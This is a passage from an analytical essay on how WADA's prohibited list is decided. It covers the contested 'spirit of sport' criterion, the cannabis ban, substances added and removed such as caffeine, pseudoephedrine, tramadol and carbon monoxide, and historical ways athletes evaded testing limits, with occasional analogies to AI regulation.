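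Defenders also argue that the performance and health criteria alone would cover ordinary training methods. Living at high altitude raises the number of red blood cells, which can improve endurance, but it can also cause altitude sickness. Hard training at sea level makes athletes faster and injures many of them. If WADA banned everything that improves performance and carries a health risk, it would have to ban both. WADA needs some judgement about values to distinguish them from EPO.

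That argument is a good reason to consider values, but it only weakly supports the current rule. Under a two-of-three rule, altitude training already qualifies for a ban on performance and health, whatever WADA thinks about the spirit of sport. The third criterion could keep it legal only if the Code required a violation of the spirit of sport for every ban. Altitude training is legal because WADA doesn't have to ban everything that qualifies. In 2006, for example, WADA's ethics panel concluded that rooms and tents that simulate altitude violated the spirit of sport, but its Executive Committee decided not to ban them.

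### The ban on cannabis

WADA has banned cannabis in competition since its first list in 2004, according to Hudzik, Huestis and colleagues in *Cannabis and sport* (2023). In 2011, three of the same writers, including WADA's director of science, Olivier Rabin, argued in *Sports Medicine* that cannabis could improve performance in some sports. They added that using harmful illicit drugs was inconsistent with an athlete's position as a role model for young people, though the Code's list of values does not include being a role model.

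WADA kept the ban on cannabis but gradually made it milder. According to its *Summary of Major Modifications and Explanatory Notes* for the 2023 list, WADA raised the urine limit for carboxy-THC, which the body produces when it breaks down the main intoxicant in cannabis, from 15 to 150 nanograms per millilitre in 2013. It wanted fewer athletes to test positive in competition because of earlier use. Positive tests fell from 400–500 a year in 2009–2012 to fewer than 100 in 2021.

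In 2018 WADA removed cannabidiol, an ingredient in cannabis that doesn't make people high, from the prohibited list. In 2021 it classed THC as a substance of abuse, so athletes who could show that they used it out of competition and that the use was unrelated to performance could be suspended for as little as one month.

Even a one-month suspension could lead to an athlete missing an Olympic race. The American sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson won the 100 metres at the US Olympic trials in June 2021, then tested positive for cannabis. She said she had smoked it to cope with her mother's death, according to NBC Sports. Her suspension ended before the Olympic 100 metres began, but she lost her place in the race because the rules also took away her result at the trials.

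In September 2021 WADA's Executive Committee approved a review of its cannabis ban. WADA attributes the review to requests from what it calls a small number of stakeholders. Three national anti-doping organizations and one sports federation wanted cannabis off the list, and two more national organizations wanted WADA to reconsider it.

The experts who advise WADA on the list divided the work between a performance group and a health group. They read the published research and athletes' public accounts of using cannabis, and four outside specialists checked that they had covered the relevant studies. Their chair also consulted WADA's ethics advisers and its Athlete Committee, whose members had varying opinions.

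The experts found compelling evidence of health risks, mainly neurological and especially for young people. They found that the evidence did not support a physical benefit to performance, though they couldn't exclude a psychological one. On the spirit of sport, they followed the ethics advisers, who thought that using cannabis conflicted with five of the Code's values. They concluded that THC "meets the criteria" without saying which ones. Since they had not found that it could improve performance, the ban must rest on health and the spirit of sport. The Executive Committee kept the ban in September 2022.

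When a substance meets only one of the other two criteria, as it did here, the open-ended "spirit of sport" criterion decides whether it qualifies for the list. WADA therefore needed a strong case that using the substance violates the spirit of sport, but it mostly just named the values involved.

| Value cited in 2022 | Difficulty | Place in the 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Health | The health criterion already covers it | Moved to anti-doping programmes |
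| Excellence in performance | WADA did not explain how cannabis conflicts with it | Now a value that athletes demonstrate |
| Character and education | WADA did not explain this either | "Character" removed; education moved to anti-doping programmes |
| Respect for rules and laws | The sporting rule is the one under review, and national laws differ | Moved to anti-doping programmes |
| Respect for self and other participants | The danger to others depends on the sport | Shortened to "respect", a value found in sport |

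WADA gave a specific reason only for the last value, which it took to include the safety of other competitors. Safety is a good reason to keep a cyclist who has just smoked cannabis out of a crowded race, but a poor reason to ban the drug in table tennis. WADA already bans beta-blockers only in particular sports, and the same document added mini-golf to the sports covered, at the request of its federation. As far as safety was concerned, WADA could have limited the cannabis ban in the same way.

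WADA also answered the complaint about private life. It argued that the amounts that trigger a positive test would be a medical problem for someone competing, or would indicate chronic use, so the rule was not "an excessive incursion into private lifestyles". The tenfold increase in the limit supports this answer for occasional users, but a chronic user may test positive without being high during the event. WADA advises athletes who live where cannabis is legal to stop several days before competing, so the ban does affect what they do at home.

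WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, also cited the laws of many countries in support of the cannabis ban, according to CBS Sports' *World Anti-Doping Agency rules that marijuana will remain on banned substances list*. This is the weakest of WADA's reasons, because it would lose force if more countries legalized cannabis, even though the drug's effects on athletes would be the same.

### The attempt to make performance compulsory

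Ten years earlier, WADA had nearly adopted a rule under which these findings might not have been enough. In 2012 it proposed that every substance on the list must have the potential to enhance performance and meet one of the other two criteria, according to World Triathlon's *Anti-Doping Update November 22, 2012* (2012). iNADO (2013), the institute that represents national anti-doping organizations, told its members that the proposal was in the first two drafts of the 2015 Code.

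The proposed rule would have kept three of the four combinations of criteria that make a substance a candidate for a ban. It would have dropped only the combination of a health risk and a violation of the spirit of sport without any effect on performance. Anti-Doping Database's *Suggested Changes in List Criteria* pointed out that cannabis might come off the list as a result. WADA could still have tried to keep cannabis on the list by arguing that a psychological benefit it couldn't rule out counted as a "potential" one.

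Camporesi and McNamee reported considerable support for making performance a compulsory criterion. But WADA restored the two-of-three rule before it adopted the Code in November 2013. A WADA text reproduced in IWF's *Significant Changes Between the 2009 Code And the 2015 Code, Version 4.0* (2013) attributes the reversal to "continuing stakeholder feedback". It counts 315 submissions recommending 3,987 changes, but it doesn't say who opposed making performance compulsory or why.

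The opponents' identity therefore remains unclear. Governments that prosecute cannabis users had an obvious motive to keep the drug on the list, but that doesn't show they led the opposition. The EU's member states objected to other proposals, such as abolishing the B sample, the part of an athlete's sample that laboratories use to confirm a positive result. Their comments on the first draft of the Code, in the Council of the European Union's *EU contribution to the revision of the World Anti-Doping Code* (2012), did not mention the criteria for the list, and neither did the Council's 2013 comments on the second draft.

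By then WADA had published a third draft. LawInSport's *First impression of the third draft of 2015 Code* (2013) described it as a retreat from the first draft's aim of intruding less on athletes' social lives. WADA discussed the draft at its May 2013 meetings, where it also raised the cannabis limit, according to SkiTrax's *WADA to Toughen World Anti-Doping Code in 2015* (2013). The two decisions may not have been connected. Cannabis stayed on the list, but far fewer users tested positive. iNADO reported that the third draft also proposed lighter penalties for cannabis and cocaine when their use was unrelated to performance, but athletes did not get a similar rule until 2021.

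Changing the criteria came up again during the next revision, when Drug Free Sport New Zealand wrote, in comments collected by WADA (2019), that the Code should focus on substances that are both harmful to health and aimed at enhancing performance. If both criteria were compulsory, only two of the four qualifying combinations would remain, and the spirit of sport would no longer affect the result. The 2027 Code keeps the two-of-three rule.

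### Unclear meaning, inconsistent use and lack of review

There is strong evidence that the meaning of "the spirit of sport" is unclear. The phrase about natural talents gives some guidance on drugs that replace training, but almost none on a recreational drug that doesn't improve performance. The list of values doesn't provide that guidance either, because WADA can find a violation without explaining how a substance conflicts with the values it cites. The 2027 edition adds more values and leaves unclear which of them count.

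WADA also seems to have applied the criterion inconsistently. It removed alcohol from the list in 2018, after years of banning it in a few sports. Yet alcohol harms health and can make an athlete dangerous to others, which were WADA's two clearest reasons for keeping the ban on cannabis. WADA could reply that individual sports can make their own rules on alcohol, but they could do the same for cannabis. The 2006 decision on simulated altitude is hard to reconcile with the one on cannabis, since WADA followed its ethics advisers in one case and not in the other. Still, a few cases can't show how consistent WADA is across the whole list. Researchers can't measure that without knowing which criteria each substance met, which WADA doesn't normally publish.

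The Code explicitly rules out outside review, so Richardson could not have argued before a tribunal that smoking cannabis was compatible with the spirit of sport. The 2022 review was thorough, but WADA decided whether to hold it, its own advisers carried it out, and its Executive Committee made the final decision.

Independent review could make even vague wording clearer, but better wording would not fix this problem. Courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care", and drivers and doctors can learn roughly what it requires from published decisions. Courts would also interpret a term like "greatly accelerate" if an AI bill containing it became law. The spirit of sport has been a criterion since 2004, but no independent body has built up a similar set of decisions on its meaning.

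## How have substances come on and off the list?

WADA does not normally publish which criteria each substance met, but outsiders can learn a good deal from its changes to the list since 2004. It has removed few substances, and its decisions to add one have taken from about a year to more than ten years.

The last column of the table gives the criterion implied by WADA's stated reason, which is not always one of the three criteria in the Code.

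| Substance or method | Change | Years monitored first | WADA's stated reason | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Off in 2004 | None | A limit could punish athletes for ordinary food and drink | None |
| Pseudoephedrine | Off in 2004, back in 2010 with a urine limit | 6 | More samples with high concentrations, and studies of high doses | Performance |
| Finasteride | On in 2005, off in 2009 | None | Laboratories could now see past its masking effect | Masking |
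| Meldonium | On in 2016 | 1 | Athletes took it to improve performance | Performance |
| Alcohol | Off in 2018 | None | Sports federations could enforce their own limits | None |
| Tramadol | On in 2024, in competition only | 12 | Widespread use, risk of dependence, and studies of performance | Performance and health |
| Carbon monoxide | On in 2026 | None | It can make the body produce more red blood cells | Performance |
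| Semaglutide and tirzepatide | Left off the 2027 list | 3 so far | Not enough evidence | Undecided |

### Caffeine

Until 1 January 2004, athletes broke the rules if their urine contained more than 12 micrograms of caffeine per millilitre. WADA then dropped caffeine from the list and began monitoring it instead. It explained that caffeine is in so many foods and drinks that a limit could punish athletes for their diet. People also break caffeine down at very different rates, so two cyclists could drink the same amount of coffee and only one would fail the test.

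WADA removed caffeine from the list because a urine test could not reliably distinguish doping from ordinary caffeine consumption. That reason has little to do with the three criteria for listing a substance. Caffeine clearly improves performance and is dangerous in large doses, so it could qualify for the list today.

Laboratories kept measuring caffeine, so researchers could compare its use before and after the change. Wim Van Thuyne and Frans Delbeke, of the anti-doping laboratory in Ghent, compared 4,633 samples from 2004 with 11,361 from 1993 to 2002. The average concentration fell after the limit ended. The share of samples above 12 micrograms stayed about the same overall but rose in cycling.

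Two Spanish studies tracked athletes' caffeine use after the limit was lifted. Juan Del Coso and colleagues found caffeine in 74% of 20,686 samples collected at competitions between 2004 and 2008, but only 0.6% were above the old limit of 12 micrograms per millilitre. Millán Aguilar-Navarro and colleagues later found that the share of samples containing caffeine had risen from about 70% in 2004 and 2008 to 76% in 2015. The median concentration rose from 0.70 to 0.85 micrograms per millilitre, still far below the old limit.

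Use probably changed so little because athletes could already take as much caffeine as was likely to help them without exceeding the old limit. Caffeine improves endurance at doses of roughly 3 to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and an athlete usually needed about 9 to approach the limit. For a 70-kilogram athlete, the useful dose is 210 to 420 milligrams, or about two to four cups of coffee, and the limit corresponded to more than six cups. The caffeine figures are therefore not evidence of what happens when a sport lifts a restriction that had limited athletes' use.

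### Pseudoephedrine

Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, came off the list in 2004, on the same day as caffeine, and athletes could then take any amount. Before that, an ordinary daily dose could exceed the limit of 25 micrograms per millilitre. The Romanian gymnast Andreea Răducan lost an Olympic gold medal in 2000 after her team doctor gave her a cold tablet containing the drug.

Many of them seem to have done so. Koen Deventer and colleagues, also in Ghent, found that 0.18% of the samples their laboratory tested from competitions in 2001–2003 were above the old limit, compared with 1.4% in 2007–2008. Cycling was the only individual sport with a statistically significant increase. Deventer and colleagues recommended that WADA bring back a limit.

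WADA's monitoring found a sustained rise in samples with more than 75 micrograms of pseudoephedrine per millilitre. WADA concluded that athletes in some sports and regions were clearly abusing the drug, and it restored the ban from 1 January 2010, in competition only, with a new limit of 150 micrograms per millilitre. The Council of Europe's *The 2025 Prohibited List* (2024) has the same limit.

The two removals come close to a natural experiment, because both stimulants became legal on the same day and the same laboratory measured both. Afterwards, high concentrations became much more common only for pseudoephedrine, the drug whose limit had been strict. If athletes had become keener on stimulants, or officials had started testing different kinds of athletes, high concentrations of both drugs should have become more common. The difference between the two drugs is therefore good evidence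 that the old ban had held back pseudoephedrine use.

The comparison is imperfect because the Ghent figures for caffeine cover only the first year after the change, while those for pseudoephedrine come from the fourth and fifth years. Some athletes may also have switched from ephedrine, a related stimulant that stayed on the list, in which case total stimulant use rose by less than the pseudoephedrine figures suggest. More use does not prove that the drug improves performance, so WADA also needed the studies of high doses, which had mixed results.

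WADA set the new limit at six times the old one. Some of the samples it had cited as signs of abuse, those between 75 and 150 micrograms, would still be legal today. WADA accepted that it might miss some abuse so that athletes could treat a cold, but the higher limit did not end false alarms. The Swedish ice hockey player Nicklas Bäckström missed the 2014 Olympic final after testing at 190 micrograms, which he attributed to an allergy medicine. The International Olympic Committee later gave him his silver medal after finding no sign that he had meant to improve his performance.

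### Finasteride and alcohol

WADA banned finasteride, a treatment for hair loss, in 2005 because it alters the levels of natural steroids in urine, which laboratories use to detect doping. The American skeleton racer Zach Lund had taken it for years and declared it on his doping control forms. He tested positive in late 2005 and missed the 2006 Winter Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that he was not a cheat but still suspended him for a year because he should have checked the new list.

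WADA removed finasteride in 2009, explaining that laboratories had learned to allow for its effect when reading an athlete's steroid levels. The drug worked as before, but athletes could no longer use it to hide steroids. A dangerous AI capability could similarly become harmless if defenders learn to counter it, as the pump-attacking model in the first section did after the quick repair. A regulator would then need a procedure for lifting the restriction.

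WADA removed alcohol from the list in 2018 for an administrative reason, not because it had judged alcohol safe in the sports concerned. The ban had applied only in competition and in four sports: air sports, archery, motor racing and powerboating. WADA left those federations to set their own limits, tests and penalties, and warned them in advance so that they could change their rules. National anti-doping organizations no longer had to test for alcohol. Beta-blockers are now the only drugs that WADA bans only in particular sports, according to its 2026 list.

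Removing a substance from the list therefore doesn't always allow athletes to use it. Counting WADA's removal of alcohol as a lifted ban would overstate how much freedom athletes gained.

### Tramadol

Tramadol is a prescription opioid for moderate to severe pain. WADA began monitoring it in 2012 and banned it in competition from 1 January 2024. Cyclists had been taking it to dull the pain of hard riding, and some riders and team doctors blamed it for crashes because it can cause dizziness and drowsiness.

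Monitoring soon drew attention to cycling, where laboratories found tramadol in 4.4% of the samples collected at competitions in 2017. But the figures didn't show whether the drug made riders faster. In 2018, Darías Holgado and colleagues reported two experiments with tramadol in 20-minute cycling tests. Riders produced about 5% more power on the drug in the first experiment, but not in the second, where they also had to do a mental task.

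WADA paid for more research, which closed a larger gap in the evidence. Lex Mauger and colleagues at the University of Kent gave 27 highly trained cyclists 100 milligrams of tramadol on one occasion and a placebo on another. The riders finished a 25-mile time trial 1.3% faster on tramadol, a gain of about 50 seconds over an hour. This trial meets Heuberger and Cohen's standard for good evidence better than most trials supporting the rest of the list.

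Sport Ireland's *Prohibited List 2024* says the WADA-funded research confirmed tramadol's potential to improve performance, and notes that many countries control the drug. WADA also cited its use in cycling, rugby and football and the risk of dependence and overdose. Tramadol is one of the few cases in which WADA's published reasons plainly cover two criteria.

Cycling's governing body, the UCI, had already banned tramadol in competition from March 2019 under its medical rules, which exist to protect riders' health. Under these rules, the UCI stripped the Colombian cyclist Nairo Quintana of sixth place in the 2022 Tour de France but did not suspend him, because it did not treat a first offence as doping. The UCI needed only to show that the drug endangered riders in its own sport, while WADA had to justify a rule that covered every sport and carried much heavier penalties.

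WADA's Executive Committee approved the ban on tramadol in September 2022 but delayed it for 15 months so that athletes and doctors could prepare. WADA also promised that, before the ban began, it would publish a washout period, which is how long athletes should wait between their last dose and the start of competition. When WADA banned meldonium, athletes had three months' notice and no reliable advice on when to stop taking it.

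WADA has kept monitoring tramadol since banning it in competition. The 2026 monitoring programme, as summarized in the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*, covers its use outside competition, where athletes may still legally take it. If many athletes turn out to use it in training, WADA could extend the ban.

### Carbon monoxide

Carbon monoxide was banned about 18 months after a news report on its use in cycling. During the 2024 Tour de France, the cycling website Escape Collective reported that leading teams were using machines that let riders inhale measured doses of the gas. The teams said they used the machines to measure their riders' haemoglobin, which is a standard medical test. The worry was that riders could also inhale the gas repeatedly to help their blood carry more oxygen. Carbon monoxide takes up some of the haemoglobin that would otherwise carry oxygen,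 and the body may respond by making more red blood cells.

The UCI again acted first, restricting the equipment from February 2025. WADA approved its own ban that September, without first monitoring carbon monoxide, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2026. Monitoring would have provided little information, because laboratories can't easily tell from an athlete's blood whether the gas came from the equipment, smoking or traffic fumes.

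WADA therefore banned use of the equipment instead of setting a limit for carbon monoxide in the blood. Its 2026 list prohibits using "re-breathing systems or equipment to deliver carbon monoxide", except for diagnosis supervised by a medical or scientific professional. WADA explains in its summary of the year's changes that it chose this wording to leave out smoking and exhaust fumes. Whether a team may use a machine now depends on why it is using it, so officials may need documents or witnesses to prove a violation.

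The summary gives one scientific reason for the ban, that the gas can increase the production of red blood cells "under certain conditions". This reason concerns performance, and the summary doesn't mention the spirit of sport or the obvious health risk of inhaling a poisonous gas. Altitude tents also raise the number of red blood cells, and WADA decided in 2006 not to ban them. The danger of the gas would be a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but WADA didn't give it.

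### Weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide reduce appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Both could help athletes in sports with weight classes, such as boxing, and perhaps runners and cyclists, who carry their own weight uphill. The drugs could also harm athletes, who may lose muscle and bone if they eat too little.

WADA has monitored semaglutide since 2024, according to Triathlon Magazine's *What Athletes Need to Know About the 2026 WADA Prohibited List*. Mile A Minute's *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027* (2026) gives the same starting year for tirzepatide, although WADA did not clarify that monitoring covered it until its 2026 programme. Sky News reported that WADA might ban such drugs before the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, according to Sport Resolutions (February 2026).

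On 10 September 2026, WADA announced that it would leave both drugs off the 2027 list. Olivier Rabin, now its senior director of science and medicine, said there was "not enough evidence available for us to conclude with confidence" that they met the criteria. One study relevant to sport was already under way, and WADA had started another on how the drugs affect athletes. The agency plans to review the question again in September 2027.

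Rabin's standard is stricter than the Code's, which requires only "potential". A powerful appetite suppressant arguably has the potential both to improve performance and to harm health, so WADA could probably have made the two drugs candidates for a ban already. It banned meldonium after one year of monitoring, on much weaker evidence than Rabin now wants.

There are good reasons to be more careful this time. Far more people take weight-loss drugs for medical reasons than ever took meldonium, so a mistaken ban would affect more athletes and lead to many applications for exemptions. The drugs are also easier to study while athletes can still take them legally. The drawback of waiting is that athletes who would rather not use them may feel pressure to keep up with rivals who do.

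A ban would also be hard to design. A ban only in competition would achieve little by itself, because a boxer could lose the weight beforehand and stop taking the drug. But semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so about 6% of it is still in the body after four weeks. If laboratories can detect such small traces, the ban would in practice also cover the last weeks of training. WADA could instead limit a ban to certain sports, as it does with beta-blockers. Its Health, Medical and Research Committee has also discussed a new category for all weight-management substances, according to Triathlon Magazine. That would save WADA from reviewing each new drug separately, but it could also cover drugs that nobody has studied in athletes.

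If WADA decides on a ban in September 2027, it could take effect on 1 January 2028, in time for the Los Angeles Games in July. If the decision is delayed by a year, the ban would normally take effect after the Games.

### Does the list mostly grow?

The list gets longer in most years, but many of the newly named substances were already banned. *Major changes to the 2021 Prohibited List* notes that some additions that year were only further examples of substances WADA had already banned. Four of the list's categories, including anabolic agents and stimulants, also cover substances with a chemical structure or biological effect similar to those named. Another category covers any drug that no government has approved for human use.

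The 2026 changes follow this pattern. WADA's summary lists five more substances and no removals. Three of the five, a drug that mimics EPO and two synthetic compounds found in supplements, are examples within existing categories. The other two, flmodafinil and fladrafinil, are close relatives of stimulants that WADA had already banned by name. WADA did extend the list's scope by banning carbon monoxide and the use of cell components, such as mitochondria, for doping. It also reworded its ban on blood manipulation to cover taking blood out as well as putting it back in, with exceptions for donations and medical tests.

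Naming a substance that is already banned doesn't change the number of banned drugs, but it can lengthen the suspension for an athlete who takes it. Under the list's rules, a stimulant that WADA doesn't name among the more serious ones counts as "specified", with a usual suspension of two years. WADA named flmodafinil and fladrafinil among the more serious ones, so the usual suspension for them is now four years.

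The list has also become milder in ways that its length doesn't reflect, for example through higher urine limits for cannabis and pseudoephedrine. Full removals are rare, which is unsurprising because athletes and federations press WADA to act when they think rivals are gaining an advantage, but hardly anyone campaigns to allow a drug that honest athletes have stopped taking.

### What prompts a decision, and how long it takes

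Evidence of use seems to prompt many decisions, but it doesn't determine how quickly WADA makes them. Laboratories found both meldonium and tramadol in many athletes' samples, but WADA took about one year to decide on meldonium and more than ten to decide on tramadol. Suspicions about Russia may have sped up the meldonium decision. Tramadol also had much wider medical use, and WADA waited for the kind of trials it never had for meldonium. Press reports preceded the carbon monoxide decision, and WADA had no data on the gas's use by athletes.

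WADA can also monitor a substance for more than 20 years without deciding whether to ban it. In 2005 its monitoring programme covered seven stimulants: bupropion, caffeine, phenylephrine, phenylpropanolamine, pipradrol, pseudoephedrine and synephrine. It has since banned only pseudoephedrine, and the other six were still on the 2026 programme. That may be the right result for each of them, but WADA does not have to say what level of use, or how many years of monitoring, would lead it to ban a substance or stop monitoring it.

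Tramadol and carbon monoxide suggest one way to shorten the wait. In both cases a single federation, the UCI, acted before WADA, by almost five years for tramadol and about 11 months for carbon monoxide. Its rules covered only cycling, where the problems had appeared, so a mistake about either substance would not have affected swimmers or footballers. AI regulators may need something similar even more than WADA does, because a capability that takes ten years to assess would by then be common in models far stronger than the one that first caused concern.

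## How have athletes got round the list and its numerical limits?

Athletes have got round anti-doping rules by staying just inside a numerical limit, by taking drugs that laboratories didn't know about, and by misusing medical exemptions. None of these methods relied on getting round WADA's three criteria. The authorities responded by banning whole families of drugs and by comparing athletes with their own earlier samples. These changes made evasion harder, but they made it harder for honest athletes to know exactly what was banned.

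### The testosterone ratio

Everyone's body makes testosterone, so finding it in an athlete's urine doesn't prove doping. In 1982 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) introduced a test that measures the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a closely related substance. The ratio is normally about 1:1, and taking testosterone raises it because the amount of epitestosterone in the urine doesn't change. The IOC treated a ratio above 6:1 as evidence of doping, according to *Geneticizing Ethnicity and Diet*.

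An athlete with a natural ratio of 1 could therefore raise the testosterone in his urine almost sixfold and still pass. Some athletes kept the ratio down by raising their epitestosterone too. Secret files showed that East German sports doctors had given athletes epitestosterone in the 1980s. Around 2000, the Californian company BALCO supplied a cream containing both testosterone and epitestosterone. Epitestosterone isn't known to build muscle, but WADA bans it by name in the 2026 list.

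WADA lowered the limit to 4:1 in 2004. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Do Not Influence the Urinary Testosterone/Epitestosterone Glucuronide Ratio* explains that researchers had found low ratios in Asian people, who excrete less testosterone, so the old limit could miss those who doped. Some people lack UGT2B17, the gene for the main enzyme that prepares testosterone for excretion, according to *Impact of UGT2B17 gene deletion on the steroid profile of an athlete*, and this partly explains the low ratios. Suppose that an athlete without the gene has a natural ratio of 0.2. He could increase it tenfold and reach only 2, half the new limit, while a clean athlete with a natural ratio of 4.5 would be over it, so no single limit could catch the first and clear the second.

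Laboratories came to use the ratio mainly as a filter. In 2011 high ratios made up 60% of the suspicious results for anabolic agents, but only a tenth of them counted as positive tests. Laboratories can settle doubtful cases by measuring carbon isotopes, which differ between manufactured testosterone and the body's own. In *40 years of fighting against doping* (2001), cycling's governing body, the UCI, says it lent a Cologne laboratory 100,000 marks towards a machine for this kind of work. But if a laboratory uses the isotope test only on suspicious samples, an athlete who keeps his ratio normal may never face it. For the same reason, nobody knows how many athletes deliberately stayed just below 6:1 or 4:1.

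### Cycling's 50% limit

EPO raises haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. The UCI had banned EPO in 1991, but no laboratory could yet detect it in 1997, so that year the UCI limited haematocrit to 50% for men and 47% for women. A rider above the limit could not race for 15 days. The UCI called this a health measure, because thick blood can clot, and did not treat a reading above the limit as proof of doping.

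In the first year, only 10 of 488 tests (2%) led to a suspension. But a rider could take EPO and stay under the 50% limit. According to Cyclingnews' *CIRC uncovers serious weaknesses in UCI anti-doping strategy*, an expert told the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which later investigated doping in the sport, that over 90% of riders had a natural level of around 42–43%. Going from 42% to 50% increases the share of red cells by 19%, while a rider with a natural level of 49% could gain only 2%. The rule therefore gave the biggest advantage to dopers with low natural levels.

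Riders could measure their own haematocrit before the authorities did and stay under the 50% limit, much as a developer could stop training just below a compute threshold. One rider with a natural level of 43–45% checked his blood in a centrifuge after taking EPO. Some riders saw the limit as permission to dope up to 50%.

Older blood samples suggest that the limit also caught clean riders. *Haemoglobin, haematocrit and red blood cell indices in elite cyclists* examined 523 samples from 92 men between 1978 and 1987, before EPO became common in cycling, and 10.3% of the samples had a haematocrit above 50%. Martin, Ashenden and colleagues (1997), in *Blood Testing for Professional Cyclists*, used ten years of Australian data to argue for a limit of 52%, which would have produced fewer false alarms.

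If 10% of samples exceeded a haematocrit of 50% without EPO, the share should have been higher in 1997, when many riders were taking it, but the UCI found only 2%. Riders were probably keeping their values below the limit, though the comparison is rough, partly because haematocrit falls during hard training and the two sets of samples came from different points in the season. The average among professionals also fell, from 46.1% in 1996 to 44.5% in 2000. Fewer riders may have been using EPO, or they may have been using it more carefully, and we can't tell which from the average.

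Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president at the time, defended the rule as a temporary health test in verbruggen.ch's *The Health Tests*. He complained that the commission's criticism helped cheats justify themselves. The rule probably worked as a health measure. Some riders had reportedly gone above 60% before 1997, so a 50% cap may well have saved lives, even if it also encouraged others to start using EPO.

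### The steroid that no laboratory knew

Athletes can evade a list of banned drugs simply by taking one that isn't on it. Pedro Delgado tested positive for probenecid, which can hide steroid use, during the 1988 Tour de France. The IOC had banned the drug but the UCI had not, so Delgado kept his victory. He denied taking it to cheat. A single worldwide list has since removed such differences between sports bodies, but it can name only known drugs.

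According to Cotton's *THG*, Patrick Arnold, a chemist and bodybuilder, looked through old research for steroids that companies had tested but never sold. Athletes linked to BALCO used one of these, norbolethone, until Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles identified it in 2002. They also used tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a new molecule made by modifying an existing drug, gestrinone. Laboratories missed THG because they tested urine only for steroids they already knew.

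*Tetrahydrogestrinone* (Catlin, Sekera and colleagues, 2004) reports the discovery of the steroid tetrahydrogestrinone (THG). In June 2003 an athletics coach sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe. Catlin's team analysed the contents with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the mass of the pieces, but at first could not identify most of the results. A trace of norbolethone suggested that the main ingredient was a similar steroid. Some fragments matched those of the steroids gestrinone and trenbolone, and the mass of the whole molecule suggested its formula. The team made the compound it suspected, confirmed that it matched, and gave a little to a baboon to check that THG would show up in urine.

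The laboratory then found THG in samples from four athletes at that summer's US championships. The British sprinter Dwain Chambers, the European 100 metres champion, tested positive for it in August.

THG was not on the list, but the rules of athletics already covered substances related to listed ones. The panel in Chambers's case held that THG was chemically and pharmacologically related to gestrinone, according to The Independent's *Athletics*. His side argued that banning an athlete without enough evidence that the drug improved performance would be unjust. The panel noted that there was no clinical evidence that THG improved performance, but decided that a chemical relationship was sufficient, The Independent reported. Chambers was suspended for two years.

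In a later BALCO case, nobody disputed that THG was a prohibited substance, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2004/O/649 USADA v/Ch. Gaines*. Athletes who used THG had relied on laboratories not knowing about it, rather than on a gap in the list's wording.

Later research supported the panel's view of the drug. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* describes a yeast test that responds to what a steroid does, whatever its structure, and reports that THG is a potent steroid. Such a test could detect designer steroids before anyone works out what they are, though it doesn't show how much faster they make a sprinter.

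### Banning drugs that resemble listed ones

WADA's list used to cover an unnamed anabolic agent or peptide hormone only if it resembled a listed drug in both structure and effect. Similarity of effect was hard to prove, because makers of designer steroids don't run studies of their drugs' effects. In March 2004 WADA made either kind of similarity enough, and the change applied immediately, according to World Sailing's *Prohibited Methods and Substances Amended* (2004). The American government partly made the same switch, from requiring every criterion to requiring any one of them, after Nvidia redesigned its chips.

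The objection to this clause is that athletes can't always tell which drugs are similar enough to listed ones to be banned. Maria Luisa Calle Williams, a Colombian cyclist, won bronze at the 2004 Olympics after taking a migraine medicine containing isometheptene. Her sample tested positive for another drug, heptaminol. The list named neither drug, but the IOC took her medal away after WADA wrote that heptaminol was similar to listed substances. The laboratory's analysis had produced the heptaminol from what was left of the medicine in her sample, so on appeal the IOC argued instead that isometheptene resembled the listed stimulants.

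The experts disagreed. Martial Saugy, who ran the anti-doping laboratory in Lausanne, pointed out that WADA had removed pseudoephedrine from the list but kept ephedrine, which is chemically almost identical. A strict reading of "similar" could have banned a drug that WADA had just made legal. WADA's Olivier Rabin argued that isometheptene did have effects similar to those of the listed stimulants.

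Calle Williams got her medal back. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2004/A/726 Maria Luisa Calle Williams v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2005) set out two conditions for treating a drug as similar to a listed substance. The authorities had to identify the listed substance it resembled, and the drug had to meet two of WADA's three criteria. Athletes could not challenge the list, but they could challenge a finding of similarity, because WADA's staff had made it without the broad consultation that precedes a listing. WADA now bans isometheptene, the drug in her case, by name, so the authorities no longer have to show that it is similar to a listed substance.

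### Drugs that no government has approved

Another clause bans any drug that the rest of the list doesn't cover and that no government health authority currently approves for human treatment. This includes veterinary drugs, abandoned drugs and drugs still in development. The clause would also ban a newly invented steroid unlike any on the list.

The case for it is mainly about health. Rabin said in The Irish Times' *Chambers warned two years may not be end of the matter* that THG "went from the test tube to the athlete", and he warned that a new drug could damage the liver, kidneys or brain. Athletes also rarely have a medical need for a drug that no doctor in the world may prescribe.

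However, approval is a poor guide to whether a drug is dangerous or improves performance. A company may abandon a safe drug because it wouldn't make money, and the clause then bans that drug without anyone checking it against the three criteria. Athletes may also struggle to find out whether any country has approved an ingredient in a supplement. The clause can miss dangerous drugs too, since approval in one country is enough to exempt a drug. WADA had to ban meldonium by name because doctors in several countries could prescribe it.

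All drugs covered only by this clause count as specified substances, so the usual suspension is shorter, which reduces the unfairness to an athlete who made an honest mistake.

### Do athletes misuse medical exemptions?

Some athletes have misused medical exemptions. Lance Armstrong tested positive for a corticosteroid at the 1999 Tour de France and later admitted that his team had covered it up with a backdated prescription. The case of Bradley Wiggins is less clear. Cycling Weekly's *TUEs don’t help you win an Olympic medal, according to anti-doping study* reports that in 2018 a British parliamentary committee accused Wiggins and his team, Team Sky, of "crossing an ethical line" in their use of exemptions between 2011 and 2013. They denied it, and Wiggins had official permission for the drugs.

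If athletes often used exemptions to gain an advantage, those who had one might win more medals. Vernec and Healy (2020), in *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games*, checked this for individual events at the five Games from 2010 to 2018. They counted each athlete once for every event entered:

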